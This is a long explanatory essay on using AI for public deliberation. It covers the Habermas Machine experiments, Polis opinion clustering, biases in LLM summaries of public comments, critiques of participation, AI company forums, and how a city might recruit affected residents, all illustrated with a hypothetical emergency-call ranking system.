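
### The 2024 experiments

DeepMind's team and its university partners published their results in *Science* in 2024. They had recruited 5,734 people in the United Kingdom for experiments on subjects such as immigration, climate change and universal childcare, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*.

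One experiment compared the system with human mediators in about 75 groups of six. Participants preferred the AI's first statement 56 per cent of the time (Taipei Times, 2024) and rated it clearer and more informative. This is a modest lead, since equally good mediators would each be preferred half the time. People playing the role of mediator wrote the human statements, so the result does not show how the system would compare with professional mediators. The system was much faster, taking seconds rather than several minutes, and the researchers regard speed, fairness and scale as more important than beating human mediators.

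Other experiments measured whether people's views moved closer together. After the full process with critiques, agreement within groups rose by an average of eight percentage points. On a question that had split 100 people evenly, this would mean four people changing sides, for a result of 54 to 46. Groups that discussed the questions without a mediator did not become less divided. In surveys afterwards, participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

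Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, and the sample used to train the system had too few people over 65. The team therefore repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the British population, and got similar results. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments.

The results on minorities depend on whether one looks at the text or at people's opinions. To study the text, the researchers represented the meaning of opinions and statements as lists of numbers and measured how close each statement was to each opinion. They found that the first statements gave minority views about as much weight as their share of the group, and that the statements revised after the critiques gave them more than their share. But according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the AI's statements were not significantly better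 or worse than the human ones at including the minority position.

Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, notes that people's support tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones. A minority could therefore gain space in the statement but lose supporters in the same session. The researchers checked whether slanted statements were shifting opinions and found no statistical relationship, so the members may instead have found the majority's arguments more convincing.

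A proportional share may also be too little for people who face most of the danger. Melanie Garson, an expert in conflict resolution at University College London, told the Taipei Times that some minorities might be too small to influence a group statement but still suffer disproportionately from the result. For example, in most groups of five or six, nobody would mention callers who have to whisper.

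### From small groups to a whole city

Two years later, Tessler and colleagues are cautious about how far these results extend. Five people's opinions fit on a page, and any of the five can see whether the statement is fair. With a thousand opinions, a system that tries to maximise endorsement might produce a short, bland text with little content. The text might also include an opinion nobody had expressed, which would be hard to notice.

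Their most concrete proposal is to work in layers. The organisers would divide 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. A resident could compare her table's statement with her own opinion, then check whether its main points appear in the cluster's statement. The researchers have not tested this arrangement.

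Layers make the result easier to check, but they could filter out rare views. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 residents stammer or might one day have to whisper to a call-taker. If the organisers fill the tables at random, about 26 of the 100 tables will include at least one of these residents, and usually only one. She would have to persuade nine others to include her concern in their statement, and it would then have to survive two more rounds of compromise with statements that mostly omit it. Seating the 30 together at three tables would produce three statements that express their concern strongly, but would remove it from the other 97.

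Because the members communicate only through the system, they face less social pressure and can be more candid, but unlike at an ordinary round table, they have little opportunity to build trust or empathy. That lack may not matter much for 1,000 strangers, but it matters more for the union and the ambulance service, which have to work together after the software is in place.

The Habermas Machine does not check facts. If all the members believe that the software never misjudges a whispered call, the machine can include that claim in their statement even if it is false. Tessler and colleagues suggest adding a stage in which participants read balanced material or question an AI system that draws on sources the organisers have vetted. The accuracy of the statement would then depend on the briefing, as it does for a citizens' jury.

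Participants in the experiments had little to gain by lying. In a real dispute, a company's employees might pose as worried patients, or opponents might overstate their objections to move the draft closer to their position. The researchers do not know how well the system would withstand this. They also expect some people to distrust any result produced by an algorithm. Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The respondents judged descriptions rather than actual AI statements, so some might change their minds after trying it.

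A less ambitious use avoids several of these problems. A human mediator working on a round table's single draft text could ask the system for wording, edit it and take it to the parties. The system could produce the next draft within a minute of receiving everyone's objections, though the representatives would still need weeks to consult their members.

### How Polis finds agreement

Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that generates a consensus statement from AI that discovers agreement among statements people have written themselves. They prefer the second because it is less likely to replace human deliberation. Its best-known example is Polis, an open-source website that dates from 2012 and does not need an LLM.

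The convener starts a Polis conversation with a set of short statements, such as "A call-taker should always be able to overrule the software". Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they cannot reply to anyone. This prevents quarrels, but also keeps participants from answering each other's arguments.

The software records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which votes differ most, and places each participant on a two-dimensional map where people who voted alike are close together. K-means clustering divides the participants into groups by assigning each person to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the middle of its members, and repeating these steps until little changes.

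To find common ground, Polis looks for what its developers call group-informed consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defines this as a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. Suppose 100 residents fall into a group of 80 and a group of 20:

| Statement | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
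| Software should decide the order of calls | 76 agree (95%) | 2 agree (10%) | 78% |
| A call-taker should always be able to overrule the software | 60 agree (75%) | 15 agree (75%) | 75% |

An ordinary poll would rank the first statement higher. Multiplying the two groups' approval rates gives about 0.10 for the first statement and 0.56 for the second, so the second is a much better candidate for common ground. A group of 20 influences this score as much as a group of 80.

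This protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with about 6.9 million votes in total. Polis always reports between two and five groups, so a minority of 30 people in a large city would almost certainly be absorbed into a bigger group. Because Polis never reports fewer than two groups, it also cannot show that a public is undivided. It reported two groups in about three quarters of the conversations.

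Even the number of groups depends on how Polis calculates it. Polis recalculates the map as votes arrive, starting each time from the last result, so early votes can affect the final grouping. When Gelauff recomputed the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. He does not claim that his numbers are more correct, but a council that reads "the city is split into two camps" should know that another calculation from the same votes might have produced four.

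The software also influences which statements people see. The median conversation had 128 statements, and participants typically voted on about 33. By design, Polis gives more weight to statements that people agree with, so it shows them more often. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports has 121 times the weight of one that everyone rejects, if they are otherwise alike. Shared opposition can be as useful to a council as shared support, but Polis is less likely to detect it. A software error switched this weighting off from March 2025 to July 2026, so conversations from that period may not be comparable with others.

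Conveners also have a good deal of influence. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements, and in about half of the conversations new statements stayed hidden until a moderator approved them. Gelauff advises conveners to clean and reanalyse the data themselves after voting ends, and to say what they were looking for.

Polis has already worked in public at large scale. Taiwan used it as part of a consultation on ride-hailing companies such as Uber. In 2022, more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations that supplied ideas to Austria's national climate assembly. The assembly met over six weekends, so its members had time for the reasoning that agree and disagree buttons don't capture. The city in the emergency-call case could also run a Polis conversation before the round table starts, then give its members both the areas of agreement and the statements that divided people.

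### Turning recordings into themes

Much of the discussion about a risk takes place aloud, at tables or in public meetings, and a note-taker writes down only part of it. Tools such as Dembrane and Talk to the City use AI to process these discussions. The software typically transcribes any recordings, then uses an LLM to extract individual claims from the text, group similar claims into themes, and write a heading and short description for each theme. If the tool links each theme to the original words, readers can check whether anybody said what the description reports.

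*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) shows how much human work such a process may still need. The paper used transcripts of community listening sessions and survey answers. Reviewers revised the AI's themes into a final set of 301, and an LLM wrote short stories with citations for 124 of them. When six of its authors checked 20 stories, they found nearly all of them readable and believable, but judged only 88 per cent relevant to their theme and 84 per cent coherent. The citations also had errors, a common problem with LLMs, which sometimes invent a reference or attach a real one to the wrong claim. Wrong citations are more dangerous in a convincing story than in a clumsy one, because few readers will check them.

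People who were at the meeting are best able to notice such mistakes, and they are easiest to reach before they go home. The city's moderator could run the software during a break and then give every table the draft themes with the quotations behind them. Each table would check for missing points, wording that changes the meaning, and different points that the software has merged. An assistant would correct the draft on a screen everyone can see and keep the first version so that outsiders can later check what changed.

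Some distortions are small enough to go unnoticed unless the speaker is present. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a paper on human-robot interaction research, an LLM replaced a participant's word "ableism" with "discrimination". The new word is not wrong, but it omits that the complaint was about the treatment of disabled people. If an LLM did the same to the association of people with speech impairments, the association's most specific objection to the software would become one that any group might have made.

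Correcting the summary in the room has limits. A participant who was too shy to speak may be too shy to object to the summary, and by late afternoon a tired group may approve any fluent text. A written form that people could return within a week would help with both problems, but neither method reaches people who were not at the meeting.

### What summaries leave out

Common automatic measures do not reliably detect when a summary sounds right but is unfair. They compare the words or meaning of the summary with those of the original as a whole. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tested one of them on a short invented debate. The measure scored a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions 0.72, and an accurate paraphrase only 0.62.

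They therefore developed a test that follows each speaker individually. A separate LLM reads only the summary and reconstructs what a given speaker said, and the researchers compare this with the actual speech. They applied the test to five LLMs' summaries of 50 European Parliament debates, which included more than 1,200 speeches.

Speakers in the middle of a debate fared worst. The two smallest models left many of them out completely, while GPT-5 showed the least bias of this kind. All five models represented speeches in less widely used languages less faithfully than English ones. This was true even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, perhaps because these had already lost some of the meaning. The size of this gap is uncertain because the test is less reliable for these languages and there were few speeches in them. Several models also included more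 of what left-of-centre parties had said.

Stronger models released since then may overlook fewer speakers in the middle of a long text. The language gap could take longer to close, because models have less text in those languages to learn from. In the city, this gap would mainly affect residents who speak the local language poorly, the same group that could not send a representative to the round table.

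AI can also help these residents by making official documents easier to read. Sharoff describes an EU project, iDem, which develops AI to do this for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. The project found that over 90 per cent of sentences in a sample of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. In one example, the software turned "life expectancy at birth" into the number of years babies "were expected to live", and rounded 76.8 years to 77. The rounding is harmless there, but in a briefing on call-ranking it could hide a small difference in waiting times.

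The largest test of whether rare opinions survive summarisation is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions and had LLMs summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict these ratings and used it to score 18 LLMs.

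For two of the questions, the researchers also asked 1,000 new participants per question whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The summaries represented those who said yes less well. On tariffs, the gap reached 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, equal to about 0.6 of a point on the raters' original five-point scale. On how AI had changed people's lives, it was only about 0.02. The researchers then used software to find opinions with unusual content, which also scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower. Randomly chosen groups of opinions showed almost no gap, so group size alone does not explain the result.

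The participants who felt they were in a minority hardly overlapped with those whose opinions were actually unusual. One participant believed that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, and apparently did not realise how rare this view was. Others felt alone in holding views that many people shared. A convener who asks only "Does anyone here feel left out?" will therefore miss some of the opinions omitted from the summary.

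The gaps are modest on average, but an average can hide that a particular point was lost entirely. If 999 residents write about waiting times and one reports that the software hung up on her when she whispered, a summary can represent almost everyone well and still omit the most useful comment.

### Which safeguards help

The easiest safeguard is to tell the LLM to be fair. Cunningham and colleagues instructed the models to give equal attention to all speakers, but this had no significant effect on the bias against speakers in the middle.

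Summarising in steps worked better. The models first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and the proposals, and then combined the results. This greatly reduced the bias from speaking order in all five models, but it did not fix the language gap. The city could use the same method for written comments, so that the software would at least process each one individually before leaving anything out.

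In the American test, quality improved as a model was given more opinions at once, up to about 100, and then levelled off. It is less clear whether their order matters. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists order bias among its findings in the introduction, but reports no meaningful effect in the analysis. Given the parliamentary results, a convener could shuffle the comments, run the summary several times and look for points that appear only in some versions.

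Having one LLM check another's summary is no substitute for asking the people whose opinions are being summarised. General-purpose LLMs were poor judges in the American test, where their ratings never had a correlation above 0.4 with people's own (1 would be perfect agreement). The specially trained model did somewhat better, at about 0.48.

Other safeguards are still mainly proposals. Enríquez and colleagues want people to approve any AI text before it counts, and systems to offer several drafts, because a single one tends to anchor the discussion. They also warn against judging an AI mediator by how much people like it, since LLMs tend to flatter their users and people seldom notice bias in a machine that agrees with them. The deeper objection is that people who build software to maximise agreement misunderstand what deliberation is for, and that objection would remain even if every draft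 were accurate.

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes linking every clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it. The software would find contributions with a similar meaning to the clause, then remove one of them and generate the statement again. If the clause changes, the contribution probably influenced it. A participant could ask what happened to her comment and challenge up to three clauses per round that misrepresent it. Members of small groups would get more challenges, since the software is more likely to overlook them. Nobody has yet tested the full design with real participants, and regenerating a long statement for each of a thousand comments could be expensive.

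Until such tools exist, the city can do a cruder check by hand. Before running the software, its staff could pick out 30 comments from the people most exposed to harm, such as those with speech impairments, and afterwards look for each comment in the summary. This would take an afternoon. It would not detect every omission, but if some of these people had written in, it would show whether the summary had left out their views.

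## The view that participation, with or without AI, can hide who decides

Even an accurate summary of residents' comments contains answers to a question that somebody else chose. Suppose the city council signs a three-year contract with the company in January, and in March invites residents to discuss how the software should treat whispered calls. Even if the lottery, the briefing and the summary were all fair, the residents would have no say in whether the city uses the software, and the council could tell journalists that it had consulted them.

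Critics of participation think it often hides who decides. Some want to give participants more power, while others doubt that reasoned discussion is the right way to handle conflict at all. Both groups have found new grounds for criticism in AI mediators and the companies that build them.

### The question and the budget

Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she ranked forms of participation by how much power they give to people who otherwise have little. The table shows her eight rungs from the bottom up, with examples from the emergency-call case.

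| Rungs | Arnstein's name for the group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Nonparticipation | The council appoints residents to a committee meant to win support for the contract |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism | A round table proposes conditions, which the council may ignore |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power | The trial cannot start until the round table agrees |

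By this standard, most round tables and citizen panels are tokenism, because they only advise. A fair lottery and a good moderator may improve the advice without giving participants more power over the decision. The budget matters as much as the formal powers. If the council has budgeted for software but not for staff, it has in effect rejected the union's proposal before the discussion begins.

Mona Sloane and three colleagues applied this criticism to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a system look fair but gives them no real influence over it. They also point out that AI developers already rely on much unrecognised participation, such as labelling images. In the city's draft agreement, the company wanted a record of every time a call-taker overrules the ranking. Call-takers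 would then be helping to train the company's product, which Sloane and her colleagues would count as work.

Defenders of round tables can accept much of this and still reject the ladder as a measure. On the ladder, more power for participants is better, but the participants are not the whole public. If eight organised groups could block the trial, they would take that power from a council that all the residents elected. Arnstein conceded that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a uniform bloc.

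Deliberative theorists also object to fixed questions. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research*, which draws on Habermas, argues that participants should be able to challenge how researchers frame a problem, not just give opinions within that frame. Renn's design discourse has a similar purpose. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) proposes milestones on the way to democratic governance of AI, which would make it harder for an organisation to present a first consultation as the end of the process.

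This helps only if the convener acts on it before the process starts. The council could publish a list of what it has already decided, what it can pay for and what is still open. Residents could then judge whether the open questions are worth several days of their time.

### Calm discussion and real opposition

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the American political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that the demand for calm, general arguments favours people who already argue that way. She cited studies of American juries in which men spoke more than women, and jurors with high-status jobs were more likely to become foreman. In the city, a retired lawyer might speak fluently about average waits, while a woman who once whispered to a call-taker from a locked bathroom might speak angrily or in fragments. The panel could easily mistake his fluency for a better argument. Sanders proposed giving more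 room to testimony, in which people describe their experience in their own way without having to look for common ground.

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe raised a more basic objection in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999). She argued that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that every consensus excludes somebody. In her view, apparently rational agreement is the temporary result of one side's dominance. She thought democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight over policy but accept each other's right to do so. If democracy offers no real contest, people may turn to nationalist or religious movements that offer one. The company and the union may have opposed interests in how many people the call centre employs. A joint statement about "responsible use" would hide that conflict, and the union might do better to campaign at the next council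 election.

Sanders's objection is the easier one to answer. Her evidence comes from juries, which have no outside moderator to allocate speaking turns, and a convener can schedule testimony before debate. Writing to an AI system would also help people who stammer, though it would favor those who write well.

Mouffe's objection is harder to answer, because better moderation would not remove the conflict she describes. *Who's Afraid of Adversariality*, an article on theories of argument, suggests that consensus still appeals to many theorists because people who must act together need to align their beliefs and intentions, and exchanging reasons seems well suited to that. The police and ambulance crews, for example, will have to work from the same queue of calls whoever wins the council election, and Mouffe gives little guidance on how to run it.

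Deliberation also doesn't have to aim at full agreement. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes a shift among theorists towards "metaconsensus", which leaves room for differing opinions. Participants might agree on which values are at stake and still rank them differently. The union and the company could sign a statement that they disagree about staffing, with each side's reasons. Mouffe would probably reply that the two sides would then fight over which disagreements belong in it. That seems right, but the council would at least be able to see the fight.

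### Agreement as the aim of a machine

A human moderator can decide halfway through a meeting that the group will not agree on a joint statement, but the Habermas Machine always selects the statement with the most support, based on how highly members are predicted to rank each one.

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation*, examines the system in light of Habermas's own theory. He thinks AI can benefit deliberation, but he sees problems with a consensus generator, including what kind of agreement it produces and who is part of it. As Zaghouani reads him, optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communication, especially if they cannot contest how the system represents them.

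To illustrate the worry about agreement, suppose the heart patient and the call-taker both endorse a trial in which call-takers can overrule the ranking. In one version, she tells him about a call that no software would have understood, and he changes his mind. In the other, they never speak, and the software finds a sentence both will accept. A survey would record the same approval in both cases, even though one person persuaded the other only in the first.

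Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation*, argues that DeepMind's researchers misread Habermas on this point. Habermas wants people to enter a discussion open to agreement instead of trying to impose their position. He does not require them to reach agreement, and in 2022 he called consensus "unattainable". Both the result and the procedure must stay open to challenge. The machine's process, by contrast, cannot end in a finding that the members' positions are irreconcilable, and the members never answer one another.

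Palomo Hernández also examines the source of the questions, which an LLM generated from examples the researchers had written. The researchers then removed any questions that seemed likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments. One example asked whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, which can imply that these taxes have already risen a lot. He concedes that a group could use the machine on its own question. He worked only from what DeepMind had published.

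Habermas himself objected in April 2025. According to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post on a report in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, he said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for future projects or services. His objection weakens any claim that the design follows from his philosophy, though it does not make the statements less useful to a group that likes them.

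Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people can criticise, revise or reject. They add that common ground can take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and that such a statement could set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. Statements of this kind would answer much of the criticism, but their experiments mainly produced statements of shared opinion.

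Another reply is to change how the system picks a winner. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) suggests rules such as "vote by veto". In a simple version with three members and four drafts, each member in turn strikes out one draft, and the remaining draft wins. The man who stammers can block the draft he likes least, even if the other two love it. The group still ends up with a statement, so the organisers would have to include "We do not agree" among the drafts to allow that result.

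Zaghouani would score each draft on more than its popularity:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects each cluster of opinions, and diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters. Erasure measures how much important criticism it omits. The four weights add up to 1. Every draft must also name an unresolved conflict, and the participants can veto the result.

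Suppose the city has two drafts. The first says emergency services should use modern technology responsibly and mentions only a mild disagreement about cost. The second supports a trial and records that residents disagree about whether a machine should rank calls at all.

| | Responsible technology | Trial with recorded disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Coverage | 0.6 | 0.8 |
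| Diversity | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Erasure | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| *Score if endorsement has weight 0.85 and the others 0.05 each* | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| *Score if endorsement has weight 0.4 and the others 0.2 each* | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The bland draft wins under the first set of weights and loses under the second, so whoever sets the weights can decide the outcome. Zaghouani therefore wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on a permitted range for each weight before the discussion starts, and to sign a record of it. The choice of weights would still be political, but outsiders could see who made it.

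### Who owns the tools

Palomo Hernández asks why Google would care about deliberative democracy, and suspects that its research on a socially useful AI system also works as marketing, because people who see less risk in AI will demand less regulation of it. The motive is plausible, but he offers no evidence that the research had this effect. In Zaghouani's summary of another article, Palomo Hernández and Oleart argue that looking for technical solutions to democracy's problems takes the politics out of them and bypasses intermediaries, such as the parties and unions that connect citizens to the state.

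Funding may also influence the research agenda. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that ideas about citizen panels and deliberation have inspired AI labs to fund research on AI and democracy. A lab has less reason to pay for research on how unions could bargain over AI.

Public bodies can find it hard to check the AI tools they buy. Suppose the city collects comments in April and June, and the supplier updates the LLM that summarises them in between. Distrust of the company is a major theme in April and a minor one in June. The city's staff cannot tell whether residents changed their minds or the new model grouped their comments differently. To find out, they would need the April comments, a record of the model and instructions used, and the right to run the old comments through the new system. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that democratic institutions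 currently lack the capacity and authority to make such tools serve democratic purposes instead of commercial or partisan ones.

Private ownership does not always prevent outside checks. Tessler and colleagues made the questions and data from the Habermas Machine experiments public, though they leave open who should train and run such a system in practice. Polis is open source, and Gelauff recomputed its opinion groups from the votes. But open-source software may pass residents' comments to a closed LLM, and then the public code shows only part of how those comments are processed. The Carnegie Endowment recommends certification, safety standards set by third parties, and hiring or training public staff who understand AI.

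A bolder reply is that the companies' size is an advantage. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* calls for a global online consultation on AI and argues that only a handful of AI platforms could reach enough people quickly. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. The argument is weak for a city that can send its residents letters. It is somewhat persuasive for a worldwide consultation, but the companies would then be hosting a debate about their own regulation.

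### Forums commissioned by AI companies

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has put the critics' arguments to a practical test by asking members of the public about its own technology. After a 2022 pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people, it began working with the Deliberative Democracy Lab, Fishkin's group at Stanford. Meta lists the forums on its website, and *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) gives the size of the first one in the table. Only the later three forums were about AI.

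| Year | Subject | Countries | Participants | Changes that Meta links to the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Bullying and harassment in virtual worlds | 32 | Over 6,000 | A "mute assist" tool that detects speech automatically |
| 2023 | How chatbots should treat users | 4 | 1,545 | User notifications, an approach to chatbot memory, a more neutral default |
| 2024 | AI agents, which act on a user's behalf | 5 | 887 | None named |
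| 2025 | AI agents, with five other companies | 2 | 503 | None named |

Meta considers a topic suitable if it is significant, difficult and broader than a single product. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta also chose the countries for the 2023 forum. An advisory committee vetted the briefing, and participants wrote their own questions for the experts, but the organisers prepared the 38 proposals that participants rated. The report groups these proposals under twelve questions, such as whether chatbots should seem human or remember past conversations. None of the twelve is about whether Meta should put chatbots in its apps at all.

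A forum on AI glasses in November 2025 shows how the options given to participants can narrow a debate. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) describes three proposals about when the glasses should record: whenever the AI decides to, after the AI asks the wearer, or only when the wearer directs it. Participants worried about bystanders who might not want to be recorded, but none of the three proposals gave bystanders any say. Participants could express part of this concern through another set of proposals, which covered whether governments should decide how people use the glasses in public.

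However, opposition among the 319 American participants to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 55 to 73 per cent. Most of the increase matched a fall in the share of people who had no opinion or were in the middle, so discussion seems mainly to have helped people make up their minds. In 2023, too, discussion made Brazilian, Spanish and American participants less willing than a control group to let chatbots use past conversations without telling users. The company published these results, so it must have wanted more than praise.

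The forums also tend to improve people's opinion of AI. The share of American participants who saw its effect on their lives as positive rose from 50 to 54 per cent during the 2023 forum and from 38 to 47 per cent during the 2025 one. Learning more about the technology may explain the change, but the change also suits the sponsors. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, which announced the 2025 industry forum, promised companies products that better match what users want, as well as more trust and legitimacy. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* likens a similar OpenAI programme to market research presented as a public good.

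DemocracyNext makes the most direct criticisms of company forums. Its founder, Claudia Chwalisz, discussed OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a speech summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. She said that the labs control the agenda and that the public's advice does not bind them. She also criticised online-only formats, narrow samples, the exclusion of people who know little about AI, and unclear effects on decisions. Not every criticism applies to every forum. In Meta's 2023 forum, for example, about four in ten participants had never used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot.

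The point about samples is partly fair. Chang and colleagues say their results apply to each country's general population because they weighted the answers by traits such as age and education. But the participants came from an online panel whose members had signed up to answer surveys, and only 9.4 per cent of those interviewed took part. That rate is higher than most citizens' assemblies get from letters. However, weighting, like quotas, doesn't account for traits it leaves out, which here may include an interest in technology.

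Unclear impact is the more serious problem. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says that participants' views guided its notifications and informed its strategy on memory, but outsiders cannot tell what Meta would have done otherwise. The best evidence of impact would be a profitable feature that Meta dropped because participants rejected it, and Meta lists no such case. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* and *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, both updated in March 2026, summarise what participants wanted without naming a product that changed.

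The organisers have responded to some of the criticism. After the 2024 forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* promised more disclosure of how Meta uses the results, and calls with past participants to tell them what came of their advice. Meta also supports independent researchers who are to evaluate the data. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that outside groups, including the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for the 2025 industry forum for balance. These steps make the forums easier to scrutinise, but the companies still decide what to do with the answers.

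Chwalisz calls the company forums useful building blocks, but she places more hope in local and regional governments, which can hold citizens' assemblies on the AI systems they use. More than 150 examples of local AI governance already exist. Unlike Meta, a city council is answerable to voters. But the council may also be buying the system, and once it has signed the contract, it has a reason to ask residents only how the system should work, not whether to use it.

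## Who gets a seat, and whether AI can speak for the absent

A council that consults residents about the call-ranking system before signing the contract has to decide which residents to ask. The principle of affected interests favours people with more to lose, so a woman who may have to whisper to a call-taker has a stronger claim to a seat than a neighbour who will probably never need an ambulance. The two have equal claims under the principle of a representative sample, because the whole city pays for the call centre. Round tables mostly select people by affected interests and citizen panels by representative sampling, and Renn's sequence uses each principle at a separate stage.

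A convener who has settled on a principle still has to find the people, and every way of recruiting them misses some.

### Whom each route misses

| Route | Reaches best | Tends to miss | A check the city could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations send representatives | Groups with an active association | Non-members, and members who disagree with their leaders | Put the representative's questions to a sample of members |
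| Lottery with quotas | Residents who belong to no organisation | Small groups, and people who distrust the council | Compare the volunteers' attitudes with a survey of the city |
| Open online consultation | People who already care about the issue | People with poor internet access or little free time | Ask participants how they heard about it |
| Direct recruitment through refuges, speech therapists or language classes | People most exposed to harm | Exposed people who have never sought help | Recruit through several services and compare what people say |

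A lottery can miss a small group even if it works perfectly. Suppose again that 3 per cent of residents stammer or might one day have to whisper. A random panel of 40 would include about one of them on average, and about three in ten such panels would include none (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30).

Volunteers can also differ considerably from residents as a whole on any trait the quotas leave out. If a fifth of residents distrust the council, and 2 per cent of them accept the invitation compared with 5 per cent of everyone else, 10,000 letters will bring in 40 distrustful volunteers and 400 others, so distrustful residents will make up 9 per cent of the pool instead of 20. Sharoff argues that invitations in specialised language also shut out people without the right background, and that institutions may ignore those who do respond because they don't write in the expected style.

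An association reaches its members more easily, but its leaders may not share their priorities. In the value-tree example, the association of people with speech impairments gave 30 per cent of its weight to shorter waits for life-threatening calls and 60 per cent to equal waits, so it preferred more call-takers to the software. If a survey found that its members would swap those two weights, the software would win by 6.1 to 5.9, and the representative would have spent eight months arguing for the option her members liked less.

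The council could draw most of a panel by lot and recruit a few members directly from the 3 per cent of residents who are exposed to the risk. Reserving six of 40 seats for them would give them 15 per cent of the votes, which is hard to defend if the panel's vote is supposed to show what residents think. Reporting the votes of directly recruited members separately would solve most of that problem. But the council can reserve seats only for people it knows to be at risk, so it needs a good list of harms first.

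### How the list of harms shapes the list of guests

The assessor noticed the three most exposed groups in the emergency-call case because somebody had thought about accents, stammers and whispering. If the only harm listed had been "wrong ranking", engineers and heart specialists would have seemed sufficient. An interest-influence grid only sorts groups that have already been identified.

For each new harm, organizers should consider inviting people who would suffer it and people who could prevent it. For example, if call-takers might stop questioning the ranking after a year, the city should hear from their trainers. If the company might reuse recordings, the city should hear from former callers and a data-protection lawyer.

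Laypeople can do some of this matching. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, gave American readers short stories about ten harms that generative AI might cause in the news media. For each harm they saw, readers named people or organisations that could prevent it and said what those actors should do. After merging similar answers, the researchers had 228 pairs of actors and actions.

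The researchers wanted advice for policymakers, so they grouped answers such as "Congress" under "government" and dropped proposals that could not become policy, such as having families intervene when somebody becomes addicted to AI-generated content. A convener should keep such answers, because invitations have to go to a specific body and families may know more about the addiction than anyone else on the list.

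### What language models add to the list

LLMs can now list both the people an AI system affects and the people who have influence over it. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, automated the snowball sampling that mediators do through interviews. Their software starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. For each role, it asks an LLM who else is affected by the system or has influence over it. It merges answers that mean nearly the same thing and repeats the question for the new roles, until no more appear or it reaches a limit.

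An LLM then plays each role and lists risks, after reading the lists from neighbouring roles in the network. The researchers tried this on a companion chatbot. In the role of a clinical pharmacist, the LLM raised the risk that the chatbot would misinterpret medication instructions. This gives a convener who had not thought of pharmacists a reason to contact one.

Zhou and colleagues compared the results with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops. Only 108 of these, or 44 per cent, matched a risk from either the software or the simpler LLM methods tested alongside it. Outside experts rated the software's best lists as more novel than those of the simpler methods. But this comparison covered only the matched risks, all of which the practitioners had already listed. The ratings therefore can't show whether the software's other suggestions were real risks that the practitioners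 had missed.

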